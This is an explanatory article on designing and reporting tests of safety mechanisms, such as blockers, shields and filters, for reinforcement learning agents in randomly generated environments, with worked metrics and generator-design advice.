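# Testing Safe Reinforcement Learning in Randomly Generated Environments: Design, Limits and Reporting

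## What a safety mechanism does and why it is tested in random environments

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. The program, or *agent*, acts in an *environment*, such as a video game, a simulated room or a physical machine. At each step the agent observes the *state* of the environment, such as its own position and surroundings, and chooses an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a goal, a crash or a time limit. The agent's *policy* is the rule it has learned for choosing an action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

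A reinforcement learning problem is usually modelled as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) state the agent's aim in the standard form, which is to maximise the expected value of Σₜ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes distant rewards count for less.

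Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room with an open stairwell in it. The designer could reward it for reaching the far door and subtract something for falling down the stairs, but how much? Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that nobody can check the right penalty before running the training. With too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a one it may learn nothing. They recommend keeping danger out of the reward and giving it a separate *cost*, which yields a constrained Markov decision process:

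maximise E(Σₜ rₜ) subject to E(Σₜ cₜ) ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, cₜ is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and d is a limit that a person picks. Because the limit applies to an average, d = 0.01 still permits one fall in every hundred episodes if a fall ends the episode. The formula also includes no check on individual actions before the robot takes them.

### One action, from proposal to execution

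A *safety mechanism* sits between the policy and the environment. It checks each action the policy proposes and may refuse or replace it.

Pranger and Könighofer use a small grid with lava and slippery tiles as a test case. On a slippery tile, the agent slides in the direction of the tile's tilt with probability 0.1, whatever action it chose. Suppose the policy proposes a step from firm ground onto a tile that tilts towards adjacent lava. The mechanism looks up the *risk* of that step, which is the probability of ending in the lava if the agent takes the step and then behaves as safely as possible. Every action on the tilted tile carries a 0.1 chance of sliding into the lava, so the risk is at least 0.1. This exceeds 0.01, one of the thresholds in the experiment, so at that threshold the mechanism blocks the step before it reaches the environment.

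The environment receives a *fallback action* instead. Pranger and Könighofer let the user choose whether the fallback is to do nothing, brake, take the least risky action available, or take the safe action the policy values most. If the risk had been 0.004, the original step would have gone through unchanged. In some states no action meets the threshold, so their mechanism permits only the least risky ones.

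The mechanism can also act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a projection, which moves the proposed action to a permitted one. In all of these designs, a test measures the policy, the check and the fallback together. Even with a perfect check, a bad fallback, such as braking on ice, can end in disaster.

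### Blockers and shields

A *blocker* learns from examples which actions to reject. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, stored every state-action pair from an agent's training, labeled each pair by whether a catastrophe followed, and trained a neural network to predict the label. They define a *catastrophe* as an outcome the experimenter has declared unacceptable, here contact with lava; running out of time counts as an acceptable failure. At test time, the network checks the action the policy rates highest. If the predicted probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold, the blocker rejects the action and checks the next-best one. If no action passes, the episode ends. The blocker needs no description of how the environment works. But because the labels mark only the step on which the catastrophe occurred,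 it can catch a step into lava but will miss a jump that lands in lava several steps later.

A *shield* rules out actions by using a model of how the environment behaves. In the original design, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, people supply that model. A program computes the shield before training from a formal statement of what must never happen and a simplified model of the environment's responses. It treats the problem as a game against the environment, and keeps only those actions after which the agent can stay out of danger whatever the environment does. Their example is a car heading for a cliff. Braking at the edge is too late, so the shield has to exclude every state from which the car can no longer stop. Pranger and Könighofer compute the same thing with probabilities:

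risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · u(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and u(s′) is the lowest probability of disaster that any later behaviour can achieve from s′. The guarantee is proved for the model, so it holds in the environment only to the extent that the model is accurate. Someone also has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer's software works through explicit lists of states, which restricts it to small problems.

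When no one can specify a model of the environment in advance, a shield can learn one and use it to predict ahead. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates the next N steps in a model that may be learned in training, and interrupts the agent if the proposed action proves unsafe within those steps. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, and estimate the probabilities from counts as the agent explores. Some of these estimates are ranges. If an action has a 10% to 30% chance of reaching an unsafe state and the application tolerates 20%, a cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it. Allowing it is riskier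 but gathers data that narrows the range. Single best-guess probabilities are worse than ranges. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields built on them can violate safety, and adds that shields on learned models generally have no guarantees for a finite amount of data.

These designs overlap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use a trained network instead of a complete model to estimate whether a whole multi-step manoeuvre will finish safely. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compared a valid check with an approximate one on simulated robots. The valid check, which simulated the consequences of an action, gave zero violations, while the approximate check, which used estimated values, reduced violations substantially but did not eliminate them.

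The same test therefore checks for different faults depending on the safety mechanism. It checks whether a blocker's classifier recognises danger in an unseen layout, whether a supplied model and the code match the environment, or whether a learned model's predictions hold in unfamiliar states.

### How a program produces environments

A *generator* is a program that produces environment layouts. Its inputs are an *environment seed*, which is a number that fixes all the random choices, and parameters such as the map size or the number of hazards. The same seed and parameters always give the same layout, so anyone with the program can rebuild a test case from a few numbers.

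Even a simple generator that places an agent, a goal and a lava cell on a five-by-five grid can produce 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 layouts. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to reach a coin, to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). It has 2³² possible seeds. Its successor, Procgen (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019), has sixteen games whose generators set the layout, the images, and where and when objects appear.

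Randomly generated environments often share the same rules. *Avalon*, by Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, generates survival tasks in which the reward, physics and available actions stay the same and only the terrain and its contents change. Kenton and colleagues express this kind of set-up as a single Markov decision process with a probability distribution P₀ over starting states, so each generated layout is one draw from P₀. The *catastrophe rate*, the share of test episodes that end in catastrophe, then estimates the probability of catastrophe under P₀. Changing the generator's parameters changes P₀, so the same mechanism can get a different rate.

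### Memorised layouts

One reason to test on many layouts is that an agent trained on only a few can memorise them. Its score on those layouts is then poor evidence of how it would perform on others.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on separate ones. All the agents reached the optimal training reward, but test reward varied widely, and agents trained on only ten mazes did badly on every type of maze. They then flipped the sign of each object's reward at random in the training mazes. At a flip probability of one half, there is nothing general to learn, so a good training score can only come from memorizing the mazes. With small training sets, the agents still came close to the optimum, and even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes they scored well above an untrained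 agent. Random starting positions and "sticky" actions (the environment sometimes repeats the previous action), both common precautions at the time, did not reliably expose overfitting.

Other work from those years had similar results. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on a single level of the game Zelda scored near the maximum on that level and often below a random policy on others. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues saw substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and some was still noticeable at 16,000. In Procgen, some games needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores. The Procgen study also trained agents on levels in a fixed order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had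 learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

Memorisation can be avoided, though. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that deep reinforcement learning generalises well when the simulated training data are diverse enough.

The basic protocol has changed little. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still trains on Procgen levels 0 to 199 and tests on levels from 200 upwards. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that the gap between training and test scores means little without the score of a random policy on the same levels. In the game heist, trained policies averaged 2.88 on held-out levels and random play 3.15, a difference within noise. Training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million raised the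 score on the training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play, but left the held-out score unchanged, which looks a lot like the memorisation seen in 2018.

The rule a policy uses to pick actions at test time also affects its score. In the game miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their own probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects and found that nine never set this rule explicitly in their evaluation code. Most of Keshari's own runs stopped at 8 million steps, about a third of what Procgen's makers recommend for the easy setting, so some of the low scores may come from short training. Anyone testing a safety mechanism should still set the rule beforehand, because it determines which actions reach the safety check.

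Nearly all of this evidence concerns rewards and policies, not dangers and blockers. We can infer fairly safely that it extends to blockers, because a blocker is also a network trained on a finite set of layouts and can memorise them in the same way. For policies there is direct evidence, since Kenton and colleagues saw agents that performed perfectly in their training environments run into lava in new ones. A shield with a hand-written model has no training layouts to memorise, but its author may still have overlooked something that only an unusual layout would reveal.

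### What else many layouts offer

A single layout also contains few kinds of danger. Safety Gym, the set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues built, has forbidden zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, buttons that the robot must not press, and moving objects. A room whose only hazard is a pillar doesn't test whether the robot avoids moving objects, and it barely tests whether the robot avoids pillars if the pillar is far from its route.

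Testing in many random rooms also shows how often the robot falls, which a single episode in one room can't. If the robot falls in 12 of 1,000 rooms with the mechanism and in 48 without it (invented figures), a reader can compare 1.2% with 4.8% and judge whether the improvement justifies the tasks left unfinished because of the mechanism.

Getting such figures requires letting catastrophes happen, which harms nobody in a simulator. Ray and colleagues call dangerous exploration in simulation "usually not concerning", whereas it could be unacceptable on a physical system. A learned blocker also needs simulated catastrophes, because its training data must include examples of what it should block.

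Testing on new cases also takes little computing time. Procgen's games run at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. At 2,000 steps per second, a thousand episodes of 500 steps take a little over four minutes, not counting the time to run the policy and the mechanism. Training one policy on one Procgen game at the hard setting takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor. Physics simulators can be slower, but where the times are at all similar to these, saving computing time is not a good reason to test on the training layouts.

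### Three questions behind one number

If a report states that a blocker reduced the catastrophe rate to 1.2% in 1,000 random environments, readers can take that figure as the answer to any of three questions.

If the blocker was trained on the same thousand layouts used to test it, the figure shows only whether it blocks danger in those layouts, and a blocker that had merely memorised them could produce the same figure. The test is still worth running, because a mechanism that fails on familiar layouts needs repair before anyone tests it further.

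Testing whether a safety mechanism blocks danger in other environments from the same generator requires *held-out environments*, which are generated layouts not used in training or tuning. The result applies only to the generator at its current settings. A *shifted test* is more demanding because it uses a deliberately different distribution. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the two kinds of test. One of its benchmarks holds out some target speeds from the range used in training. Others train the agent with obstacles and goals near the centre of the map and test it on structurally different tasks.

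Testing with more random seeds does not show whether a safety mechanism blocks danger in the physical world, because every layout comes from the same generator and runs on the same simulated physics. If the simulated robot always brakes within ten centimetres and the real one needs thirty on a wet floor, testing in a million generated rooms will not reveal the difference. Such differences make up the *sim-to-real gap*, and evidence about them has to come from outside the simulator.

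## Defining danger and scoring what the mechanism blocks

### Catastrophe and acceptable failure

For a robot that crosses a room, a collision is an obvious catastrophe and a timeout is an acceptable failure. Other cases are less clear, such as a slow scrape along a wall or a moving cart hitting the robot while it stands still. Testers have to decide whether these count as catastrophes before the first episode. If they decide after seeing the results, they can lower the catastrophe rate by relabelling a few collisions as scrapes.

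A program should be able to check the definition of danger at every step. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* defines a state *s* as a failure when a margin function g(s) is negative. For a round robot, g could be the distance from its centre to the nearest obstacle minus its own radius. The program has to compute g often enough that a fast robot can't pass through a thin obstacle between two checks.

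Each episode should get exactly one outcome. If the robot hits a pillar and then reaches the goal, the episode counts as a catastrophe. Otherwise, a robot that hit a pillar before reaching the goal in every episode would get a perfect score.

### Labelling the actions

Outcomes describe whole episodes. To score the mechanism's decisions, the tester also needs a label, dangerous or safe, for each action the policy proposes.

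A written rule is the easiest source of labels. *GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on Atari video games with an external rule that marks every action in every state as permitted or not. Its mechanism executed the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. Such a rule is easy to inspect, but the labels used to test the mechanism have to come from a source it doesn't use. If the same rule supplied them, the mechanism would miss no dangers by construction, however bad the rule was.

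Recorded outcomes are independent in that way, and Kenton and colleagues used them to train their blocker. But they exist only for actions the agent carried out. When a mechanism blocks an action, the recording doesn't show what the action would have done, so the tester can't tell a correct block from a false one.

A simulator gets around this, because the tester can copy it and try out the refused action in the copy:

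1. Before the proposed action takes effect, save the complete state of the simulator, including speeds, the state of the random number generator and any memory inside the policy.
2. Load that state into a second copy of the simulator.
3. Execute the proposed action in the copy, whether or not the mechanism refused it.
4. Let a rule chosen beforehand pick the actions that follow, until the copy reaches a catastrophe or a state known to be safe, such as a standstill in a room where nothing else moves.
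5. Record the label and discard the copy. The original run continues with whatever the mechanism decided.

In an environment with random events, one copy shows only one possible outcome, so the tester repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh random numbers. The action is labelled dangerous if the share of repeats that end in catastrophe exceeds a threshold set in advance. At 2,000 simulation steps per second, a single pass over 50,000 actions with 20 further steps each takes about nine minutes. A hundred repeats take about 15 hours on one processor core, so it may be better to label only a random sample of the actions.

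### Why the label depends on what happens next

Step 4 can change the label. Suppose a robot drives at 1 metre per second towards a pillar 0.8 metres away. It chooses an action every 0.2 seconds and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.5 metres to stop (v²/2a). The policy proposes to keep driving, which brings the robot to 0.6 metres from the pillar. If the copy then brakes, the robot stops in time and the label is "safe". If the copy instead follows the policy and the policy keeps driving straight, the robot hits the pillar and the label is "dangerous".

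One option is to assume that the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action, which is how Pranger and Könighofer define risk. The label then records whether the action removed the last chance to avoid harm. A safety mechanism needs this information, but finding the safest behaviour requires a model of the environment or a long search.

Continuing with the policy itself is easier, but it labels every step of the straight drive as dangerous, even when there is still plenty of room to brake. A mechanism that correctly waits until braking is necessary would then appear to miss many dangers.

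A practical compromise is to simulate what happens if the robot continues with the fallback action. One of the mechanisms in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* does this while the robot is running. It simulates the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and permits the action only if the simulated robot reaches a known safe state within a fixed number of steps. When used to label test cases, this method tends to label some safe cases as dangerous, because a fallback that can only brake will crash in some states where swerving would have saved the robot. If the mechanism under test already works this way, the labels need a better continuation or a longer simulation, because otherwise the test just repeats the mechanism's own calculation.

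The length of the simulation also affects which actions the mechanism blocks. Pranger and Könighofer's example code for their software computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and blocks actions for which it exceeds 0.05. A fall that takes 16 steps does not count toward that probability.

### Danger that begins several steps earlier

If the robot in the example drives on for one more step, it will be 0.4 metres from the pillar but need 0.5 metres to stop. It will then hit the pillar whatever it does, even though the collision is still two steps away at full speed.

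A one-step blocker like that of Kenton and colleagues permits this fatal move because its training labels mark only the final step. It first intervenes 0.2 metres from the pillar, when the next step would touch it, and by then blocking further driving doesn't help. More training examples with the same kind of label won't fix this. The CoinRun experiments, covered in a later section, had the same problem.

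*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes the situation with two sets of states. The *failure set* contains the catastrophes. The *safe set* is the largest set of states in which the agent can remain forever without a failure. A robot 0.4 metres from the pillar at full speed is in neither set, because it hasn't crashed but can no longer avoid crashing. The paper defines a perfect filter as one that replaces every action that could take the agent out of the safe set, and no others.

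This suggests defining an action as dangerous, for testing, if it leads from a state with a way out to a state without one. Actions proposed after that point belong in a separate count, because blocking them can't prevent the catastrophe. The tester can also report how many steps passed between losing the last way out and each catastrophe. If most collisions became unavoidable only on the final step, the blocker is missing danger it was trained to detect, but if they became unavoidable ten steps earlier, a one-step blocker is the wrong design.

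### When the designer allows some risk

On a slippery floor, almost any action may carry a little risk, so a shield needs a threshold above zero. A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode, however. If each of 50 steps adds a 1% risk of disaster, each one passes a threshold of 0.01, yet the robot comes to grief with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that the standard probabilistic shields, which judge each action on its own, therefore give no guarantee about the total. (MDP is short for Markov decision process.)

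They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit in every environment without sometimes interfering with a policy that is already safe. In the proof's example, chance sends a robot into one of two corridors with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut that ends in disaster, and the designer allows a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one corridor stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the robot proposes the shortcut in one corridor, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. Blocking the shortcut in either corridor therefore interferes with a safe policy, while allowing it in both permits the policy that always ends in disaster.

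This conflict disappears when the permitted risk is zero. For any limit between zero and one, a tester shouldn't expect a shield to guarantee safety without restricting some safe policies.

### An example with a thousand rooms

The figures in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them. A robot crosses 1,000 held-out rooms in which nothing else moves, one episode per room, first without the safety mechanism and then with it. The table also includes a robot that never moves.

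| | Collisions | Timeouts | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism off | 120 | 30 | 850 |
| Mechanism on | 9 | 201 | 790 |
| Robot that never moves | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

With the mechanism on, the policy proposes 50,000 actions. The tester labels them with simulator copies and finds 500 dangerous ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 491 | 9 | 500 |
| Safe actions | 990 | 48,510 | 49,500 |
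| All actions | 1,481 | 48,519 | 50,000 |

The nine missed dangers match the nine collisions, as they should if a dangerous action makes a collision unavoidable. A collision without a missed danger would suggest a wrong label or a room where the robot started too close to an obstacle to avoid it.

The usual measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Mechanism on | What it hides |
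|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe rate | Episodes ending in catastrophe ÷ all episodes | 9 ÷ 1,000 = 0.9% | Whether the robot did anything useful |
| Task success | Episodes reaching the goal ÷ all episodes | 790 ÷ 1,000 = 79% | Whether the other episodes were timeouts or collisions |
| Missed-danger rate | Dangerous actions allowed ÷ dangerous actions | 9 ÷ 500 = 1.8% | How many safe actions the mechanism also blocked |
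| False-block rate | Safe actions blocked ÷ safe actions | 990 ÷ 49,500 = 2% | Which false blocks cost the robot its task |
| Precision | Dangerous actions blocked ÷ all blocked actions | 491 ÷ 1,481 ≈ 33% | Missed dangers, and how rare danger was |
| Intervention rate | Blocked actions ÷ all proposed actions | 1,481 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 3% | Whether the blocks were right |
| Time to first violation | Steps before the first violation in an episode | Needs the step of each collision | Episodes without any violation |
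| Longest run of violations | Most unsafe steps in a row in an episode | 1 at most, if a collision ends the episode | How many separate violations there were, and how severe |

The mechanism blocks 98.2% of the dangerous actions and only 2% of the safe ones, yet about two thirds of its blocks are mistakes because danger is rare. There are 99 safe actions for every dangerous one, so a 2% error rate on the safe actions produces more false blocks than there are dangerous actions. If 10% of the actions were dangerous instead of 1%, the same mechanism would block 4,910 dangerous actions and 900 safe ones, and its precision would be about 85%. Precision therefore can't be compared between two tests unless danger was about equally common in both. Precision still matters in practice, for instance if a person has to look into every block.

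The mechanism made 491 correct blocks, but there were only 111 fewer collisions with it than without it. Without the mechanism, each room can contribute only one collision, because the first ends the episode. When the mechanism blocks a dangerous action, the robot survives and may propose the same action again. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* mentions earlier control studies in which a policy that didn't account for the filter kept triggering it by attempting unsafe actions. If the robot tries to move towards one pillar 50 times, a blocker that recognises the pillar scores 50 correct blocks. Counting an unbroken series of dangerous proposals as one encounter is fairer.

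The false-block rate has a similar weakness because it counts all false blocks equally. A false block in the middle of an empty floor delays the robot briefly, while repeated false blocks in the only doorway prevent it from completing its task. The tester should therefore check where the 990 false blocks occurred.

### Violations over time

An average time to first violation would cover only nine of the 1,000 rooms in the example, because the other 991 had no collision. If the mechanism prevented the late collisions but not the early ones, the average could get worse even though safety had improved. The share of rooms still free of collisions after 10, 20 and 50 steps is a better measure. Slow robots also do well on it simply because they take longer to reach the first obstacle, so it is useful to report distance travelled as well.

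Some violations don't end the episode, such as driving too fast or entering a forbidden zone. A total count then doesn't distinguish one long violation from several short ones. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) compare two paths around a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. The longest unbroken stay in the zone is eight steps on one path and three on the other. To calculate their measure, they divide the longest run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length, then average the highest value from each batch of episodes across batches. In episodes of 50 steps, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06.

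Eckel and colleagues developed the measure for training, where they consider long violations more harmful than occasional ones. That is plausible for a robot in a hot area, but the length of a violation is irrelevant at a stairwell, where one step too far can cause a fall. The measure takes the highest value in each batch, so larger batches tend to score worse, and comparisons need batches of equal size.

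### Warning signs without a catastrophe

Catastrophes are rare when a mechanism works well, and it is hard to find out what went wrong from only nine collisions. Recording the smallest margin g in each episode is a simple way to get more information, because it shows how close the robot came to an obstacle even when it didn't touch one.

*Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) uses a more elaborate signal called a *certificate*, a number that a neural network computes for each state in a series of related tasks. The number should be zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It should also fall at every step until the agent reaches the goal, and be lower at the start of each task than at the end of the one before. The network learns from successful and failed paths that a planner produced on the first few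 tasks. The agents under test then attempt later tasks, and the score is the percentage of states that break one of these conditions.

In the main car experiments, the algorithms trained on five tasks and were tested on 15 others. Across the experiments, algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. In tasks with obstacles, the scoring accounts for part of this correlation, because it counts every step after a collision as a violation.

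The certificate is also a flawed test of a safety mechanism because its value should fall at every step. A robot that stops and waits can therefore register violations even when waiting was the safe thing to do, and many fallback actions consist of stopping. The method also assumes an environment without random events, and each of its tasks differs from the one before by a regular change, such as a start or goal moved by a fixed distance, whereas random rooms vary far less regularly. Certificate violations can help locate the states in which a policy goes wrong, but they cannot replace the catastrophe rate. Collecting them requires no catastrophes during the test, although the planner's failed paths must include some.

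### The comparisons every test needs

The catastrophe rate with the mechanism on means little without the rate with it off. Both runs should use the same rooms, starting positions, trained policy and rule for choosing actions. The comparison should also include the robot that never moves. Its catastrophe rate is zero, compared with 0.9% for the mechanism, so ranking by catastrophe rate alone would put it first. In rooms with moving obstacles, it also shows how many collisions happen to a robot that does nothing.

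Testing with and without the mechanism in the same rooms allows a room-by-room comparison, which is needed because different changes can produce the same totals. In the example, timeouts rose by 171. This could happen if all 111 prevented collisions became timeouts and the robot also timed out in 60 rooms it used to cross. The totals would be the same if all 111 became goals and the robot timed out in 171 rooms it used to cross, but the mechanism would then interfere far more with the robot's ordinary work.

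A policy that learned with the mechanism in place may never have experienced a collision, so switching the mechanism off can make it look worse than a policy that learned without protection. The tester should therefore also run a policy trained without the mechanism for comparison.

Finally, a random policy behind the mechanism takes the robot into situations that a trained policy avoids. Heck and colleagues tested their shields with a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent that had learned to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. In one drone delivery task, they set the permitted risk at 1% and used a shield that judged each action by how much it raised the risk. Behind this shield, the greedy agent had a 0.1% chance of disaster, but the random agent had a 5.2% chance, well over the limit. With the permitted risk at 20%, the shield let through every action of the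 greedy agent, which ended in disaster 24% of the time. The random agent stayed at 5.2%, so testing with either agent alone would have missed one of the two failures.

The choice of policy also affects the intervention rate. In a larger version of the drone task, a classical shield, which permits only the safest actions, refused about 1% of the timid agent's choices and 84% of the greedy agent's. In another task, a slippery corridor with a pit, the shield refused 98% of the greedy agent's choices, although this agent's unshielded risk was 12.5%, below the experiment's most lenient limit of 20%. A report that gave only the shield's catastrophe rate, which was zero, would omit these figures.

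### What a test adds to a proof

Running a shield in a thousand rooms can test whether the assumptions of its safety proof hold for the system the team built, but it can't change whether the proof is valid. The theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, for example, assumes that every episode starts in the safe set, that the environment's behaviour doesn't change over time, and that a perfect filter is available.

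The paper's valid filter, which simulates each action followed by the fallback, had no violations. Its approximate filter had some, but fewer than either of two training methods that used no filter. These counts come from five training runs. The experiments used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In one, a simulated car drives to a goal among four pillars. In the other, it follows a circle inside a square wall. The paper attributes the approximate filter's violations to errors in a neural network's estimate of whether the car was safe.

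The zero is consistent with the proof and suggests that the code works as intended. It is weaker evidence that the model is accurate, because the filter presumably made its predictions with the same simulator the car drove in. It also doesn't show how well the filter works in new layouts, since the walls and pillars stayed in place and only the car's starting position varied.

A proven shield can also fail when the agent's observations are translated into the wrong state. TempestPy, the software by Pranger and Könighofer, needs a user-written function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the shield's model, for example by rounding a position to a grid cell. If this function puts the robot one cell away from its true position, the shield allows or blocks actions based on the wrong cell. The model itself can also contain mistakes. For MiniGridSafe, Pranger and Könighofer's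 collection of small grid environments with random events and other agents, the software generates the model automatically from the environment's definition, which removes one source of copying errors.

If the proof guarantees zero risk, a single catastrophe in 1,000 rooms means that the model, the sensing or the code is faulty, or that an episode began in a state the proof excludes. If it permits a risk of 1%, ten catastrophes are consistent with that limit, and the tester has to compare the observed rate with it (a later section explains the confidence intervals this requires). The tester can also find faults when no catastrophe occurs by logging, at each step, which next states the model allows and which state actually follows. If a state that the model rules out occurs even once, the model or the sensing is wrong.

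A safety proof is less certain when it relies on a learned model. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* estimates a range for each transition probability, and its guarantee holds only if the ranges contain the true values. The experiments set the overall confidence at 95%, so up to one learned model in twenty may not be covered by the guarantee. Sampling also can't prove that an event never happens. If nobody knows which transitions are possible, the method has to assume that every possible transition has at least a stated minimum probability, and a rarer one could break the guarantee.

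The unsafe results from shields built on single best guesses occurred with small and moderate amounts of data. The shields that used ranges met the safety requirement, but with too little data the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet it. The study measured safety on 15 episodes at a time. A shield with a true catastrophe rate of 1% per episode would have no catastrophe in 15 episodes about 86% of the time, so a test of this size can detect a badly wrong model but will usually miss a slightly wrong one.

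## Building the generator and choosing the test environments

### From a list of hazards to parameters

Before writing any code, the tester should list everything in the intended setting that could cause a catastrophe. For the robot that crosses a room, the list might include pillars, open stairs, moving carts, glass doors, wet floors and a faulty distance sensor. Each hazard needs a parameter in the generator that controls how often it appears and how severe it is. A hazard without a parameter never occurs in the test, and the tester can't detect the omission from the catastrophe rate. The tester can check for omissions by counting how many rooms contain each listed hazard and in how many episodes the robot came close to it.

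Generators tend to vary what is easy to change. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, listed 55 environments suitable for testing agents on new cases. The starting state, such as the arrangement of objects, varied in 76% of them, but the dynamics, meaning how the environment responds to actions, varied in only 35%. They explain that rearranging objects is generally easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. This bias is a problem for safety tests because a change in dynamics, such as a different braking distance, can be more dangerous than a new arrangement of objects.

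The settings below are invented for a robot half a metre wide.

| Parameter | Possible setting | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Obstacles, start and goal at random positions | The route rarely passes a hazard | Few collisions even with the mechanism off |
| Obstacle density | 2 to 12 obstacles per room | The generator runs out of space and places fewer | Actual counts fall short of the requested ones |
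| Gap width | Doorways of 0.6 to 2 metres | Narrow doorways are too rare to learn anything from | A histogram of the widths in the finished rooms |
| Dynamics | Braking at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second squared | The robot never drives fast enough for braking to matter | Results are the same at both ends of the range |
| Sensor noise | Typical distance error of 0 to 5 centimetres | The noise is too small to change any decision | The same rooms without noise give identical decisions |
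| Moving objects | 0 to 3 carts | Carts run into a robot that could not have escaped | The robot that never moves also has collisions |

### Setting the distributions

The difficulty of a test depends on how often the generator draws each value, as well as on the range. If the generator draws doorway widths evenly between 0.6 and 2 metres, only one doorway in 14 is narrower than 0.7 metres. A test of 1,000 rooms with one doorway each then has about 70 doorways this narrow, and the robot may time out before it reaches some of them.

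The right distribution of doorway widths depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to estimate how often the robot would crash in a particular kind of building, each width should be about as common in the test as in those buildings. A test for finding faults should include far more narrow doorways, but its raw catastrophe rate would then not estimate the crash rate in those buildings.

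Parameters also affect each other. Crowded rooms have narrower gaps, so a generator that draws density and gap width separately will sometimes draw a combination that no room can have. If it silently redraws until a combination fits, crowded rooms with wide gaps will be missing from the test. The tester should therefore plot the properties of the finished rooms rather than the requested values.

### Discarding impossible rooms

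Random placement produces some rooms with no route to the goal. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a grid maze with randomly placed blocks, where some arrangements have no solution and many others are trivially easy. (Some of the methods they survey learn to generate useful levels instead, which a later section covers together with environments chosen by an adversary.)

In a small grid, the unsolvable layouts can be counted. An open 5 by 5 grid with an agent, a goal and two lava cells has 25 × 24 × 253 = 151,800 layouts, because the two lava cells can occupy the remaining 23 cells in 253 ways. If the agent moves only up, down, left or right, two lava cells can cut the grid in two only by occupying both neighbours of a corner. The layout is then unsolvable if the agent or the goal is in that corner. This gives 4 × 2 × 22 = 176 unsolvable layouts, or about 0.1%. The share grows quickly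 as the generator adds more lava.

A search program can find such layouts by marking every cell the agent can reach from its start. For a round robot in a continuous room, the program first enlarges each obstacle by the robot's radius and then searches for a path for the robot's centre.

This filter can also delete the hardest solvable rooms. If the search program adds a safety margin of 10 centimetres on each side of the robot, it will reject every doorway narrower than 0.7 metres, although the robot fits through one of 0.5 metres. A time limit on the search has a similar effect, because the program is most likely to run out of time on long, winding routes. The worst filter keeps only rooms that some trained policy has crossed, because it removes the rooms where such policies fail.

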